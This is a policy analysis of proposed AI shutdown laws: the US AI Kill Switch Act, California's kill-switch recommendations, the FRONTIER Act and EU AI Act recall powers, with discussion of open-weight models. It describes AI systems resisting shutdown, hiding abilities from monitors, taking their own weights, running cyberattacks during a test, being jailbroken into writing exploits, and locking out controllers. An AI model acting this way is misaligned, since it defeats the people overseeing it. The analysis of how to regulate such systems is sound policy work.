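Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as reasons for the bill. According to the release, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" for that shutdown.

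The draft that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach therefore probably did not influence the wording, though it became the main argument for passing the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the same thresholds, reporting deadline and penalties in the introduced version.

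The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules for the companies the bill covers. Each company would have to be able to:

- stop the system from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps in proportion to the danger, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

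The power to suspend a "use pattern" could matter most for open agents, because the provider of a hosted model could use it to refuse every request from one faulty agent program. Either the company or the department could identify the pattern.

The department could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds. In the first, an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission.

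All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, and the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered Hugging Face's computers, but the fact that the model was unreleased would still be a problem. Before the June shutdown, Amazon's researchers had shown that a person could get Fable 5 to write an exploit. That is misuse of a model that follows instructions, and probably none of the four kinds of incident. The emergency power might therefore not cover either of the two examples the sponsors use to justify it. Congress could fix the testing gap by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

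Before issuing an order, the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The action it ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had acted. Officials would then check that the company had complied, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

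A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers would earn $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that daily revenue. Defying the order for 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was offline, could cost $380 million. For other violations the limit is $2 million a day, and a company that corrected a minor or technical fault within 30 days would pay nothing.

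### Which copies the bill would reach

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It imposes duties on a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

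| Who | Operates the system | Offers access to others | Earns $500 million a year from it | What it would have to be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that only publishes weights | Perhaps, for its own use | No | Unlikely | Nothing |
| Laboratory that publishes weights and sells access | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Its own service, if it earns enough |
| Cloud company hosting someone else's open model | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Its own service, if it earns enough |
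| Hospital running its own copy | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Hobbyist | Yes | No | No | Nothing |

A laboratory that only publishes weights gives people a copy to run themselves. That seems different from offering an interface or hosted service, though a determined official might argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism". The hobbyist falls outside the tests and would also benefit from a separate exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use.

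The cloud company is the only party in the table that could stop a model somebody else made. But only its revenue from the system in question counts. If it hosted ten open models and earned $100 million a year from each, it would take in $1 billion and might have no duty for any of them. The threshold for computing power could exclude more systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model would have cost $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier experiments. The bill gives no rule for deciding whether those experiments count or who is responsible for a retrained copy.

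In a CNBC interview that his office reposted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu confirmed that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. He called them "a difficult problem" because a company can't fix a model once people have copied and changed it.

The bill's text is less clear than Lieu's answer on the second row of the table, a company that sells access and also publishes weights. The company would need the ability to "shut down such technology", which, read literally, includes copies it does not control and so cannot shut down. A court would probably avoid that reading, but adding SB 1047's phrase "controlled by a developer" would remove the doubt.

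The department could also change who has duties. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that, and consider how developers make their weights available. It could then exempt publishers or give them new duties. If it required publishers to be able to shut down every downloaded copy, they could comply only by not publishing. A decision that important should be in the law itself, so that Congress has to vote on it.

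Small developers might benefit more from the voluntary shutdown standards that the department would publish within 180 days. An open agent's maintainers could follow these standards even if they were too small to have any duties.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed by then, a member will have to introduce it again.

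### California's second attempt and a rival federal bill

On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend new AI safety rules by 16 November, including how to require a kill switch. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, connects this change of position to public alarm over the summer's hacking incidents. The order did not require any company to build a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise, and the switch they were to consider was for frontier models, the most advanced ones (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

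The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to write independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

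Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This improves on the federal bill, under which officials would check a shutdown only after ordering one. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the federal bill, describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. That scenario is a good reason to test a switch in advance and keep it separate from the system it stops.

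None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority". They will have to decide whether a company's "models" include downloaded copies. Borrowing SB 1047's definition would exclude those copies.

A federal law could override part of California's plan. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The list doesn't include shutdown orders, so California might keep its kill switch but lose the audits and reports that would help officials decide when to use it. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary Trahan published on 19 November instead describes preserving state laws that protect people better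 than the federal one, but no bill text had followed. Lieu has said he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A sensible developer of an open-weight model would have to make that comparison before publishing the weights, when it can still change the result.

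### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for both a stop button and a power of recall. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients doctors should see first.

If a hospital used an open agent to rank emergency patients, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require that its staff have a way to stop it. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not high-risk systems, so the requirement applies through the organisation using a copy, even if the original developer is not involved. Article 14 would help with accidents like Yue's runaway OpenClaw agent if the system were high-risk, but it gives nobody outside the organisation a way to stop the agent.

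Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that do not comply. Open models that pose a systemic risk are not exempt.

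The request goes to the provider, who may have no control over most copies. A company that retrains an open model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and most forks would use far less.

If a system presents a risk and breaches the Act, Article 79 lets a national authority require both its provider and the company using it to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If they fail to act, the authority can restrict the system. This is closer to a legal kill switch for an agent with many scattered copies than anything in the US bills, because the order can go to whoever is running a copy. But the authority still has to find them, and a hobbyist's agent could remain out of reach because the Act's duties for users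 don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

### What a recall of downloaded weights could mean

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to" return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. The Act has no separate definition for models. If the same meaning applies to them, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt at a recall, even if most copies kept running.

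A provider could close its own hosted service, which would take effect at once. It could also delete the weights from its website and ask repositories to do the same, a step the Act calls a withdrawal. That would prevent some new downloads. The provider could then ask everyone who had a copy to delete it, but many repositories let people download without giving a name, so it might not know whom to ask. Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded a model, the provider has addresses for 10,000, and half of those people delete their copies. The recall would remove 5,000 copies, or 10%. Requiring people to register before downloading would raise that percentage, but it wouldn't help with copies they passed on to others.

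A developer might not be able to stop people from using a model by withdrawing its licence. Many developers publish weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to use and modify the work as long as people follow its terms. A court or government could still prohibit the use. A developer who wanted to be able to withdraw permission could write a licence that ends when a regulator orders a recall. Companies with lawyers would probably obey it, and the developer would have grounds to sue those that did not. Many people would no longer consider such a model open source.

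In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the copy protection from DVDs, spread across the internet. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and in 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered it to stop posting the program and linking to copies. The magazine argued that an order was pointless because DeCSS was already everywhere. The judge rejected that argument because it would have let each offender escape by pointing to the others, and an appeals court agreed with him in 2001. People elsewhere still kept their copies, and some printed the code on T-shirts. An order against one publisher of dangerous model weights could be worth having for the reason the judge gave, though it would probably not stop people elsewhere from using their copies.

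### Where else the law could act

Every copy derives from a model the developer once held, so some people want the main controls applied before release. California's recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, so that officials could measure the models' hacking ability.

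Such tests can find known dangers, and a developer can respond as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. But they can't find everything. Amazon's researchers discovered their jailbreak after Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic could still fix it for everyone. A publisher of open weights could not do that, which is a good argument for testing the most capable open-weight models for longer before release. That would not justify delaying a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

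Laws could place shutdown duties on hosts and operators, who can obey them because they run the copies. Cloud companies could have to keep verified contacts for customers who rent large clusters and be ready to suspend those customers, much as SB 1047 proposed. Companies that use agents for risky work could have to keep a tested stop control. These duties would cover many legitimate copies, regardless of who made the model. They would do little about a criminal with a private machine, and checking every tenant of every small server would invade many people's privacy for a modest gain.

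**Liability.** Courts can make people pay for damage even if no one has designed a kill switch. Lost Coast Outpost reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

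That division is sensible for agents. A volunteer who publishes code for free can't insure against every use of it, while a company selling a product built on that code can test it and raise the price to cover the risk. The threat of a lawsuit also gives operators a reason to stop a misbehaving agent before anyone orders them to. But it is unlikely to deter operators who are anonymous or have no money, as the person behind MJ Rathbun may have been, and damages paid months later come too late to stop the agent.

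Even without a special rule for open models, hacking, fraud and harassment committed with them are already crimes. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* notes that the US government's strongest measures in response to Kimi were aimed at fraudulent access to US models and smuggled chips rather than at open weights.

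The 2024 conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but it is harder to defend unchanged now that AISI has found that an open model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Ordinary criminal law is still mostly adequate once an agent has caused harm and police know who ran it, but it helps little in the hours before police identify that person.

### Could a government abuse the switch?

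The June directive gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls this kind of shutdown a new instrument of state power that the government can use immediately and on its own authority. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

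Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can argue that the power to order a shutdown already exists, and that their bill would add a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a right to appeal. That would be an improvement on an unexplained letter. But the bill would not repeal the export law, so an official who could not meet the new conditions might still act under that law. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when.

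Two additions to the bill would make abuse harder without delaying emergency shutdowns. An order could lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it, as emergency police orders do under Germany's new cyberattack law. The bill could also require the government to publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. As drafted, the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might learn little about why a service was shut down.

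Open weights protect against this kind of abuse because a government that switches off a hosted model for political reasons can't switch off the downloaded copies. The hospital's scheduling agent, which runs on the hospital's own machine, would have kept working through the June shutdown. Any law requiring downloaded models to have a remote off switch would take that protection away, and the criminals it targeted could still remove the switch.

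### Are model weights speech?

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and treated publishing it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption source code. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the code was protected expression and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

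Publishers of weights could argue that requiring permission before release would be the same kind of restraint. But programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of weights that way, which weakens the analogy. The court in the DeCSS case accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what it does when someone runs it. Courts might treat weights similarly, or decide that they are not speech at all.

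Either way, the argument is strongest against restrictions on publishing and much weaker against orders to stop running an agent. A court that orders someone to halt a program attacking a bank is restricting what the program does, and the operator can still publish the code. Lawmakers who want a shutdown power that survives a legal challenge therefore have another reason to apply it to running an agent rather than publishing its code.

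### Competition and foreign models

A universal shutdown requirement would favour closed models, because only their providers could meet it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued against open weights partly on the ground that free copies could undermine the investment needed to build frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answers that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they are worth the price, and that losing customers to free substitutes is ordinary competition if they are not. It compares open models to Linux, the free operating system on which Android and much of cloud computing are built.

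The reply is convincing about investment but doesn't address the safety problem, since a cheap model can be good for customers and still be impossible to recall. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids most of the damage to competition by exempting companies whose revenue from a system is below $500 million. However, this means a small company could host a very capable open model for thousands of customers without being required to have a way to stop it. A threshold based partly on a model's tested abilities would deal with this better than one based on revenue alone.

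National rules also do not cover developers abroad. Transformer points out that in the week of the June directive, Moonshot and Z.ai released new coding models under open terms. If the United States had restricted publication by its own companies, Moonshot could still have published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Americans could have downloaded it. Some would have switched to it because they had no American alternative.

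This is a serious problem for controls before release, which need agreement between at least the United States and China to cover the best open models, but it matters much less for duties on hosts and operators. An American cloud company would have to suspend a dangerous agent whether it ran on Ergo or Kimi, and a European authority could give the same order to a hospital using either. Transformer accepts that export controls can add "friction and time", and a few months of delay can be valuable if defenders use them to repair vulnerable software. But once the weights are public, a government that wants to stop an agent has to deal with the people and companies running it, wherever the model's developer is.
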